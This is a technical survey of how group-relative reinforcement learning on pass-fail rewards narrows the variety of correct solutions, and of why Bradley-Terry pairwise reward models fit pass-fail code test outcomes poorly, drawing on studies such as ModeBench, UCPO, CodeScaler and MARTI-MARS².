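| Pass rate | Frequent correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The probability of the rarer answer rises briefly to about 12%, falls back to 10% by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and then keeps shrinking towards zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but, with very large groups, doesn't change the path the probabilities follow.

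Small groups make GRPO more likely to lose correct answers. In an experiment with three equally likely correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO amplified whichever one happened to come up more often until the policy collapsed onto it. A correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and every group without it can lower its probability further. The expected gradient on a rare correct answer becomes too small to matter, but it stays positive as long as the policy sometimes fails, so Lochab and colleagues go slightly too far in calling this pruning irreversible.

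In real language models, answers share parameters instead of each having a separate score, so an update that makes one correct patch more likely also changes the probability of many others. The softmax model predicts the direction of the drift, but measuring its size requires experiments.

### How much variety disappears

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench for this purpose. Its verifier returns the solution mode of each correct answer as well as the verdict, so no second model has to judge whether two answers are really different. There are five kinds of task:

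| Task | What the model writes | Two answers share a mode if they have | Average known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank vertices | The same colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target number | The same calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that finds a divisor of each of four numbers | The same four outputs | 229.4 |
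| MathIR | A series of operations that solves an equation | The same intermediate equations | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients within nutritional limits | The same ingredients | 18.2 |

In one Countdown problem, the model has to make 18 from 3, 6 and 9. Both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 / 3 work, and they count as different modes.

The main measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem belong to different modes. If q_c is the share of correct answers in mode c, this probability is 1 − Σq_c². In the softmax example above, it falls from 0.375 to about 0.20 while the pass rate rises from 40% to 90%. A count of different correct answers could rise over the same period, because a better policy produces more correct answers.

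d'Aliberti and colleagues trained three models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 384 problems of each kind, with 16 rollouts per problem and eight passes through the data. They tested them on 128 other problems. They used GRPO, Dr. GRPO (which leaves out the division by the standard deviation) and MaxRL (which gives each pass more weight when passes are rare). For Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. With GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the number of extra modes that a model found in eight attempts, beyond the first, dropped by 98 to 99% for the smallest model and by 42 to 72% for the other two. On the Python task, Qwen2.5-3B at first solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

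Collapse can also cut off the learning signal, because identical responses all get the same reward and Dr. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. On the Python task, nearly all of the smallest model's responses in each group of eight were different before training, and all eight were identical afterward. Only 1.5% of its training groups contained both passing and failing responses.

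Large commercial and open models also give very little variety on these tasks. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 equally common modes. On 128 harder graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts at each Python problem found only one to four of several hundred modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of these models to compare, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the lack of variety comes from pass-fail training.

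### Practising each solution equally

One remedy, mode replay, breaks the link between how common a solution is and how much training it gets. When a rollout finds a new mode for a problem, the trainer stores that answer, up to 16 per problem. Later updates add a term that raises the probability of every stored answer, weighting each mode equally however often the policy finds it. The ordinary rewards and advantages don't change.

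The table gives the change from adding replay, averaged over the tasks. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes.

| Model | Method | Change in pass@8 | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Dr. GRPO | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MaxRL | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | Dr. GRPO | +0.44 | +0.27 |
| Falcon3-1B | MaxRL | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dr. GRPO | +0.28 | +0.13 |
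| Qwen2.5-3B | MaxRL | +0.15 | +0.09 |

The gains in pass@8 are surprisingly large for a method meant to preserve variety, partly because ordinary training went badly in several cases. In a single run with a 7B model, MaxRL's pass@8 on MathIR fell to zero, while the version with replay reached 0.74. On PantryPlan, where the same model started strong, the two finished almost level at 0.76 and 0.78. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned the Dr. GRPO baseline separately for each task, it improved on four of the five, but replay kept a large lead in diversity on the two tasks where they report that comparison.

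In another test, the trainer weighted stored modes by how often fresh rollouts found them, instead of equally. Pass@8 was about the same, but the smallest model found 0.32 fewer extra modes per problem. Most of the gain in correctness therefore comes from practising past successes, while equal weighting adds the variety. Replay needs extra computation but no extra rollouts, and it can only preserve solutions the policy has already found. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 7B model on eight problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, replay raised the share of passing rollouts by only 1.4 percentage points.

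A KL penalty works well when the base model already has the right kind of variety. On PantryPlan, Dr. GRPO with a strong penalty reached a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for replay. On MathIR, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for replay. This fits Dymetman's analysis, in which the penalty pulls the policy towards the base model's own mix of solutions, good or bad.

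### One attempt against many

Much of the concern about mode collapse comes from results on repeated attempts. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions more quickly that its base model could already reach, and that it can reduce the number of problems solved within many attempts. Later results are mixed. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem. It lowered the share of problems solved from 87.5% to 76.7% on AMC23 and from 62.8% to 54.6% on OlympiadBench, lowered it slightly on two others, and raised it slightly on the remaining two. MaxRL reached 85.0% on AMC23, so the loss depends on the training method as well as on the reward.

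In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on the MATH500 benchmark. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with one answer per problem from 36.0% to 71.8%, but the model's success within 64 attempts fell slightly, from 94.8% to 93.0%. For the 3B model, accuracy with one answer rose from 48.6% to 63.8%, while success within 64 attempts barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.0%. Of the 11 trained models with a reported result for 64 attempts, only the two trained with GTPO lost more than five points on that measure. The twelfth, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy with one answer late in training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

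Results like these are only indirect evidence of how many different solutions a policy produces. If a policy passes a problem with probability p, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula doesn't depend on how many different solutions contribute to p. Lochab and colleagues treat this measure as coverage of distinct correct solutions, but a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 100% on it.

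Success over many attempts falls when the pass rate drops close to zero on some problems, even if the average pass rate on a single attempt improves. Suppose a base model passes each of two problems 10% of the time. It averages 10% with one attempt and nearly 100% with 64. If training raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average becomes 45% with one attempt and 50% with 64. Mode collapse could cause this if a method that works on most problems crowds out the one that the second problem needs. Yu and colleagues found that training methods that kept more solution modes also did better over 64 attempts. The rank correlation was 0.81 across six methods for the 3B models and 1.00 across five methods for the 7B models. With so few methods to compare, they rightly call the link exploratory.

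### Changing the target

Lochab and colleagues change the objective so that the best policy gives every correct answer the same probability. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps GRPO's total positive advantage for a group but shares it out differently. Among n passing rollouts, rollout i receives the fraction

wᵢ = (1 − τ)/n + τ · (1/πᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/πⱼ)

where πᵢ is the policy's probability for that response and τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two rollouts pass and the policy gives the first response three times the probability of the second. GRPO treats them equally. With τ = 0.5, the first gets 37.5% of the total and the second 62.5%.

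| Model | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: UCPO | 64 attempts: GRPO | 64 attempts: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

On average across five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO did better than GRPO over 64 attempts on all three models, but its single-attempt accuracy was about two points lower on the smallest. Its lead over the best competing method was much smaller, at 0.2 to 0.8 points. The largest gain over GRPO on any one benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, amounts to four problems out of 30. Lochab and colleagues also measured variety more directly, by the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. That share rose from 18.2% to 21.5% on average.

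Giving every correct answer equal probability is a questionable target when answers are long. The proofs assume a finite list of answers and, in part, treat each one as a whole strategy, but the formula above uses the probability of a particular text. A familiar solution in unusual wording can therefore get the same boost as a new idea. For patches, there are far more ways to write a long, cluttered fix than a short one, so equal probability for every correct text would favour long, cluttered fixes. The target makes more sense when a verifier can sort answers into modes, as in ModeBench.

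Dymetman would keep the filtered model as the target and change how training measures the distance to it. KL(π ‖ p), where π is the policy and p is the filtered model, is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers some probability, as every ordinary language model does. The opposite direction, KL(p ‖ π), is finite. To minimise it, a trainer can sample answers from the base model, keep those that pass, and train the policy to imitate them. This penalises the policy for missing any answer that the filtered model gives, but it requires many samples when the base model rarely passes. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues, with whom he worked, tried a range of measures between the two directions and found a trade-off between precision and variety. He also cites Long Li and colleagues, who found improved results with both single and multiple attempts.

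Yu and colleagues offer a diagnosis rather than a new training method. Developers often watch a policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, and take a fall as a sign of collapse. But the entropy of complete answers has three parts:

H(answer) = H(pass or fail) + p · H(answer, given a pass) + (1 − p) · H(answer, given a failure)

In Dymetman's five-answer example, the base model has an entropy of 2.26 bits. The filtered model, which removes only the wrong answers, has 1.52 bits. A model that always gives the same correct answer has zero, because it has also lost all variety among correct answers. Entropy falls at both steps, so a drop in entropy alone doesn't show whether the model has improved or collapsed onto one answer.

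The experiments support this distinction. GTPO brought average token entropy close to zero early in training, yet it scored 61% on MATH500 with the 3B model and 71% with the 7B model, close to GRPO at both sizes. On the same questions, failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones for all 12 trained models, and the difference was statistically significant for ten. When Yu and colleagues grouped the valid solutions by strategy, the trained models kept between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of strategies, a much smaller loss than in ModeBench. The two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of a mode, so neither result is a general rate of collapse.

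### When concentration is harmless

A user who reports the `kernS` bug needs one working patch. If the policy always writes the same sound fix, losing the alternatives doesn't hurt that user, and consistent code may be easier to review. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that additional modes aren't valuable in themselves and that some may be risky or expensive.

Variety is useful when conditions change after training. In another ModeBench test, d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers from a model, removed an option such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked which answers still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid alternative among the eight. Lochab and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this benefit. If a change can rule out any one of the three correct answers in Dymetman's example, a policy that divides its probability equally among them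 keeps at least 67% of it on working answers. The filtered model keeps at least 56%, and a single-answer policy may keep none. Real changes are seldom the worst case, so the proof is stronger evidence that relying on one answer is risky than that the shares need to be exactly equal.

Variety also helps when the verifier makes mistakes. If the tests wrongly accept a patch and the policy has learned to write only that patch, a reviewer who asks for eight attempts gets the same fault eight times. The frequency effect makes this more likely, because it favours the most common passing patch whether or not it is the best. Rewards that distinguish between passing patches could change which patch the policy learns to favour.

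None of these experiments measured solution modes in repairs to whole repositories. Counting modes would be harder there than in ModeBench, because two patches can give identical results on every test and still behave differently on untested inputs.

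## Why pairwise preference models fit pass-fail outcomes poorly

Pass-fail labels give every passing patch the same value, so a developer who wants a finer score has to train a model to produce one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward models usually learn their scores from pairs of answers in which an annotator preferred one to the other. Test results can supply pairs too, if a passing patch is treated as preferred to a failing one. Such pairs leave a lot out, but reward models for short programs have learned useful scores from them. Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue in the R4P paper that the lack of a ranking among correct patches "precludes" this kind of training, and they give the Bradley-Terry model as an example.

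### From comparisons to scores

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to turn the results of paired comparisons into a score for each item. Every item i has a positive strength uᵢ, and its chance of beating item j is its share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. Writing each strength as uᵢ = exp(sᵢ), and dividing top and bottom by exp(sᵢ), gives the form that reward models use:

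P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here s is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

To fit the scores, one looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss to minimise. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

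L = −log σ(s_w − s_l) = log(1 + exp(−(s_w − s_l)))

The slope of this loss with respect to the winner's score is minus the probability the model gives to the wrong result. Training therefore adjusts the scores most for pairs the model ranks wrongly, and the adjustment for other pairs is smaller but never zero. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the task and the answer. Lambert calls this kind of loss contrastive because it comes from comparing examples instead of evaluating each one alone.

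Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what must be true for the formula to describe human preferences. Each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer that then looks better. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer an answer follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The size of the gap between two answers' scores then comes from the disagreement between annotators, so when 73% of them prefer one answer, its score should be higher by 1.

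Test results contain no such disagreement. Unless the tests are unreliable, a passing patch beats a failing one every time the two are compared, so the results can't be used to measure how far apart they are.

### Four patches, six pairs

Suppose the policy makes four new attempts at the `kernS` bug. Patch A gives `kern` a value before the code reads it. When `kern` has no value, patch B skips the code that reads it. Both pass. Patch C fixes the bug for the reported input but breaks the code for another input, and patch D edits the wrong file. Both fail.

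If patches A and B pass and patches C and D fail, A and B each beat C and D, which accounts for four of the six possible pairs. The other two pairs, A with B and C with D, are ties. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so developers normally leave tied pairs out of the training data. The remaining labels don't rank the passing patches against each other, or the failing ones. If the trained model scores A above B, that order comes from its earlier training or from what it learned on other pairs.

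Eight failed patches form 28 pairs, all of them ties, so an issue that the policy never solves contributes nothing to a pairwise preference model. In the baseline software runs with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, more than half of the groups were uniform, meaning that their patches all passed or all failed. A reward model trained on pairs would learn nothing from those groups.

Statisticians extended the model to cover ties long ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) require a winner to be ahead by a clear margin η:

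P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ − η)

A tie gets whatever probability remains after both sides' chances of winning. Davidson (1970) gives the tie its own weight, which depends on the strengths of both items:

P(tie) = ν√(uᵢuⱼ) / (uᵢ + uⱼ + ν√(uᵢuⱼ))

In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal, and both can describe the four patches. In Rao and Kupper's version with η = 5, two patches with equal scores tie 98.7% of the time, and a patch that scores 10 higher than another wins 99.3% of the time.

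But these models would learn from the ties that C is as good as D. Two chess players who keep drawing are probably about equally strong, but two patches that both fail may differ greatly in quality. C needs one more correction, while D doesn't address the bug. They tie because there are only two possible results. Leaving out the tie avoids teaching the model that the patches are equal, though the model then learns nothing from the comparison.

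### A gap with no best size

Suppose that A and B share one score, and C and D share a score that is lower by d. The total loss over the four pairs with a winner is then 4 log(1 + exp(−d)).

| Score gap | Chance that the passing patch wins | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.77 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0002 |

Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Statisticians call this problem separation, and it also occurs in ordinary logistic regression when some combination of the inputs predicts every outcome perfectly. Modelling the ties doesn't solve the problem. In Rao and Kupper's version, raising the margin from 5 to 10 and the gap from 10 to 20 cuts the loss over all six pairs from 0.05 to 0.0004, and further increases keep lowering it.

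The same difficulty appears in Sun and colleagues' theory of reward models. They prove that, with enough comparisons and some conditions on the true reward, a neural network can recover the differences between rewards. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and the estimated chance of winning, and this factor grows without limit as p approaches 1. They conclude that annotators should compare answers whose rewards are fairly close. Pass-fail pairs are the opposite case, because the passing answer's true chance of winning is 1.

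Real reward models still produce finite scores, partly because regularisation penalises extreme values. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared scores, with the scores centred on zero, it equals λd² for the four patches, and the total loss now has a minimum at a finite gap. That gap is about 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the differences in the gap come only from λ.

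The other reason is that the same parameters score every answer. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with the chatbot arena, a public ranking in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model averaged over 26,000 comparisons, enough to estimate a separate score for each one. Reward modelling often has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, while separate scores would need at least the order of N log N. A reward model therefore has to compute the score from features of the text, an approach that dates back to Springall in 1973. If no setting of the network's weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all the scores increases the loss on the wrongly ranked pairs, so the best-fitting scores are finite. But a large network may rank every training pair correctly, and then the gap between scores depends on when training stops.

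### No line between pass and fail

Adding the same number to every score for one issue doesn't change the differences between those scores, so it doesn't change the loss. Suppose a reward model scores passing patches 3 and failing patches −2 on one issue, and passing patches −4 and failing patches −9 on another. The gap is 5 on both issues, so the loss is as low as if the two issues had the same scores. But failing patches on the first issue score higher than passing patches on the second, so no single cut-off separates passes from failures.

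*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this objection for human preferences in general, where the problem makes it hard to set a trusted acceptance threshold. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a single patch can't tell from a Bradley-Terry score alone. The paper proposes a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on an ordered scale. The predicted chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Extra labels of good, normal or bad then teach the model which part of the scale an answer belongs in. Those labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks of general preferences by only 0.3 to 1.0 points. The small gain is unsurprising because ranking two answers doesn't require knowing how good either one is. Pass-fail data already includes an absolute label for each answer, and converting the data to pairs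 discards it.

Comparing answers to different tasks would restore some of the lost information. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both answers to have the same prompt, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, human comparisons across prompts are more accurate on average. With test results, a trainer could pair a pass on one issue with a failure on another. Such pairs put the issues' scores on a common scale, leaving one unknown constant for the whole dataset, which a few labelled patches could determine. However, a model could get many of these comparisons right just by recognising which issues are easy.

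### The constant in group-relative training

The unknown constant doesn't affect GRPO's advantages if the raw scores are the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which cancels any constant shared by the whole group, and the constant doesn't change the standard deviation. In a mixed group whose passes all score above its failures, the best passing patch gets a positive advantage and the worst failing patch a negative one, whatever the constant is.

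A preference model's lack of a pass-fail threshold matters when every patch in the group is wrong. If four failing patches score −1, −2, −2.5 and −4, their GRPO advantages are 1.27, 0.35, −0.12 and −1.50, so training makes the first patch more likely even though it fails. A pass-fail reward would give all four an advantage of zero. The advantages would be the same if the scores were a hundredth as far apart, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

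This can help if the top patch is a near miss like C, because the policy gets a signal from an issue it never solves. But the loss never trained the reward model to rank failures. If the top patch scores highest because of its tidy comments, the policy learns to write tidy comments.

### What the loss does learn

A Bradley-Terry model trained on pass-fail pairs learns to rank passes above failures. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every pass scores higher than every failure.

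If A and B pass, C and D fail, and the model scores them 3, 0.5, 1 and −2 respectively, it ranks three of the four pass-fail pairs correctly and gets B and C the wrong way round, so the AUC is 0.75. The share of wrongly ranked pairs can never exceed the average loss per pair divided by log 2, so a low enough loss guarantees few ranking errors. Here the share is 0.25 and the bound is 0.43.

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 for a Bradley-Terry reward model that scores short contest programs. The model was tested on programs from a training run of Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems. It was trained on pairs from the same kind of run on the same problems, so its AUC may be lower on new problems.

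Passing programs averaged a score of 10.94 and failing ones 3.77. Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula would turn that gap of 7.17 into a 99.9% chance that the passing program wins, but individual scores vary so much that the failing program scores higher in about one pair in eight. Calibration is the agreement between a predicted probability and how often the event happens. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues call the scores well calibrated but report only measures of ranking and separation, which don't test this.

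Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, which they call order consistency. They regard accurate probabilities as an additional and possibly harder goal of the Bradley-Terry model. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as doubling every score or taking its exponential, leaves the best answer on top. Correct ranking is therefore enough for choosing the best of eight patches, but GRPO also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the second-best patch an advantage of 0.45. Taking exponentials keeps the order but changes that advantage to −0.05, so training would make that patch slightly less likely.

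### Training on one patch at a time

If ranking is the goal, pairs are not the only way to reach it. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier on each answer separately, with "won" or "lost" as its label, and using its log-odds as the reward. Pass-fail data makes this even simpler because every patch already has a label. The standard pointwise loss is cross-entropy:

L = −log σ(s) for a pass, and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a failure

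With a pass-fail classifier, a score of zero means a 50% chance of passing, which provides the threshold that pairwise scores lack. The classifier can also learn from issues where every patch passed or every patch failed. But if it gets every patch right, it can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme. Scores can therefore grow without limit when labels are perfectly predictable, whether or not the model is trained on pairs.

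Pointwise training also has a weakness, because it rewards a model for predicting how hard the issue is, even if the model can't tell good patches from bad ones. If patches for half of the issues pass 90% of the time and patches for the other half pass 10% of the time, a model can cut its cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 by predicting 90% or 10% from the issue alone. Its AUC over all patches is then 0.90, but its AUC within any one issue is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The Bradley-Terry loss on pairs from the same issue stays at 0.69 for this model, so that loss doesn't reward predicting difficulty.

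Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, turn this advantage of pairs into a theorem. They assume that the expected reward for answer a to task x has two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

The model can learn f, which depends on the answer, but it may be unable to represent b, which depends only on the task. The theorem compares two methods that use squared error. One fits the observed rewards directly. The other removes b by fitting the differences between the rewards of answers to the same task.

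For a finite set of candidate models, the bounds on the squared error within tasks are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

Pointwise: ε + (F² + FR)/M + v/N

Pairwise: F²/M + (v + FR)/N

M is the number of tasks and N the total number of answers. F is the largest value a candidate model can output, R is the largest possible reward, and v is the noise in the rewards. The term ε is the error that remains because even the best candidate model can't represent b. More data doesn't shrink this term, and only the pointwise bound contains it. With 1,000 issues and eight patches for each, the FR term is also eight times smaller in the pairwise bound. These bounds are upper limits on the error, but Lee and colleagues also construct a case where the pointwise method fails and the pairwise one succeeds.

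For linear models, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias from b, but it can make the estimates noisier when the answers to a task have similar features, as patches for the same bug may often have. Results from earlier experiments are also mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work on mathematical reasoning where pairwise training did better than fitting the values directly, and work on Atari games where neither method was consistently better.

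The theorem doesn't cover the Bradley-Terry loss, and the loss it does cover avoids two of the problems above. With rewards of 0 and 1, the target difference is 1 between a pass and a failure and 0 for a tie. A gap of 1 fits all six pairs in the `kernS` example exactly, so the best gap is finite and ties need no special treatment. This loss is equivalent to subtracting each issue's average from its labels and scores, then fitting each score to its label separately. GRPO makes the same subtraction when it computes advantages.

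| Training loss | Best gap in the `kernS` example | Use of ties | Pass threshold | Gain from recognising easy issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pairs within an issue | Infinite | Left out | None | No |
| Cross-entropy on single patches | Infinite | Every label counts | Score of 0 | Yes |
| Squared error on differences | 1 | Pulls scores together | None | No |

The theorem's assumption holds only approximately for pass-fail rewards, because difficulty can't lower every patch's chance of passing by the same amount when some chances are already near zero.

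### Bradley-Terry rewards for short programs

Pass-fail labels can still be used for Bradley-Terry training, as CodeScaler shows. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the DeepCoder problems, using tests as the reward, and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, and added pairs in which the loser was a program written for a different problem. They then trained the reward model on all these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

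They then trained new policies with GRPO, using the reward model's score instead of tests. To avoid rewarding broken code, they gave a reward of 0 to any answer that didn't contain exactly one block of valid code. A valid answer with score s got ln(1 + exp(s)), which is always positive. This transformation makes the unknown constant matter again. Scores of 2 and −2 become rewards of 2.13 and 0.13. If the constant for that problem is lower by 8, the rewards are 0.002 and 0.00005, so even the better program gets barely more than code that doesn't parse. The effect was probably small here, because the formula barely changes scores near the reported averages of 3.77 and 10.94.

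The table gives the share of generated programs that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks of short programs. DeepCoder's tests were carefully checked, while the other two collections contain synthetic problems with automatically generated tests.

| Training problems | Model | Tests as reward | CodeScaler as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.01% | 38.56% |
| DeepCoder | Qwen3-14B-Base | 39.12% | 43.35% |
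| KodCode | Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.54% | 35.26% |
| KodCode | Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.73% | 39.44% |
| rStarCoder | Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.43% | 36.07% |
| rStarCoder | Qwen3-14B-Base | 38.42% | 40.60% |

CodeScaler did better in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues attribute to its denser reward. On KodCode and rStarCoder, better tests may also explain part of the gain, because the reward model was trained on DeepCoder's carefully checked tests, while the comparison policies had only automatically generated ones. On DeepCoder, both rewards came from the same collection of tests. When Zhu, Zhou and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems without tests, the 8B model reached 39.60%. That is about one point more than the same method achieved on DeepCoder alone, though they present it as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model.

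The safeguards explain only part of CodeScaler's success. With SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model, the 8B policy averaged 29.3% without the safeguards and 32.0% with them. Switching to CodeScaler added another 6.6 points. The quality of the tests used to build the pairs also mattered. A version trained on programs from KodCode, which has automatically generated tests, led to scores 0.7 to 4.4 points lower on all three benchmarks that Zhu, Zhou and colleagues reported for this comparison.

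### Pairs from partial passes

AceCoder (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also trains a reward model on pairs of programs, but compares them by the share of tests each one passes. According to Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, a program counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of the tests, and the pass rates of the two programs in a pair must differ by a minimum amount. A program that passes nine tests out of ten can therefore rank above one that passes three, although both would fail under a rule that requires passing every test. Test suites can thus provide some of the relative information that a single pass-fail result lacks.

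In the CodeScaler experiments, AceCoder's 7B reward model worked less well as a reward than the tests did. On DeepCoder, the 8B policy reached 33.2% with the reward model and 37.0% with the tests, and the 14B policy reached 38.2% with the reward model and 39.1% with the tests. The AceCoder and CodeScaler reward models differ in more than the pairing rule, so Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of CodeScaler that counted any program passing more than 70% of the tests as correct.

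| Benchmark | Strict pairs | Partial-pass pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80% | 24.20% |
| CodeContests | 33.94% | 35.04% |
| MBPP | 75.90% | 71.09% |
| CodeForces | 19.61% | 21.44% |
| Average | 38.56% | 37.94% |

The results don't clearly support their conclusion that the strict rule is better. They argue that a program that passes most tests may still contain a logical error. But partial-pass pairs did better on two of the four benchmarks, and the strict rule's higher average comes entirely from MBPP, a collection of short, easy exercises. When the reward models only picked the best of eight programs, the strict version was ahead by less than one point on every benchmark.

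### When the same labels favour pointwise training

In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the Bradley-Terry loss directly with a squared-error loss, and Bradley-Terry did much worse. They also started from the DeepCoder problems, sampled eight programs per problem from each of several models, and labelled every program with the tests. They then fine-tuned one copy of an 8B Skywork reward model on pairs of programs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and another on single programs by minimising (σ(s) − r)², where s is the reward model's score and r is the test result, 0 or 1. They tested both versions on programs for 175 LiveCodeBench problems, written by models before and after reinforcement learning.

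| Reward model | AUC, programs from before training | AUC, programs from after training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Squared error on single programs | 78.7% | 79.3% |

The Bradley-Terry version performed worse than the model it started from, which may be partly due to how performance was measured. Wang and colleagues don't state whether they computed the AUC within each problem or over all programs together. An AUC over all programs would favour the pointwise version, which learns how difficult each problem is, and would penalise the Bradley-Terry version for per-problem constants that its loss doesn't determine. Their other two measures, a rank correlation and an accuracy based on the median score, have the same ambiguity.

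Wang and colleagues wanted to use the reward model to choose one of the programs that had passed a problem's public tests. Only the ranking within a problem matters for that choice, so AUC computed within each problem would have been the fairest test. The better AUC also had little effect on the share of problems solved, which changed by −0.3 to +2.2 points across five configurations when the pointwise model was used for the final choice.

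CodeScaler and Wang and colleagues started from the same problem set but got opposite results with the Bradley-Terry loss. CodeScaler chose better among eight candidates than the general-purpose Skywork model, averaging 44.2% compared with 41.2%, while Wang and colleagues' version did worse than the Skywork model it started from. CodeScaler's pairs came from a policy that improved during training, and they included programs written for other problems. The loss alone doesn't determine the outcome, but neither project tested whether those choices explain the difference.

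Evidence from mathematics favours pairs, with similar complications. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge single steps of a solution. In the PRM800K dataset, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. They argue that training with cross-entropy on such lopsided labels leads a model to accept plausible but wrong steps. On the PRMBench benchmark, one widely used model accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones.

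Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on correct and incorrect continuations of the same partial solution reduced the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%. The loss accounts for only part of this reduction, because the method also gradually increased difficulty and added many pairs that used a later step of the solution as a wrong next step, which enlarged the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. The model could also accept fewer wrong steps by scoring all steps lower, since the loss doesn't control the overall level of scores, but Agrawal and colleagues report that a balanced measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect steps improved as well.

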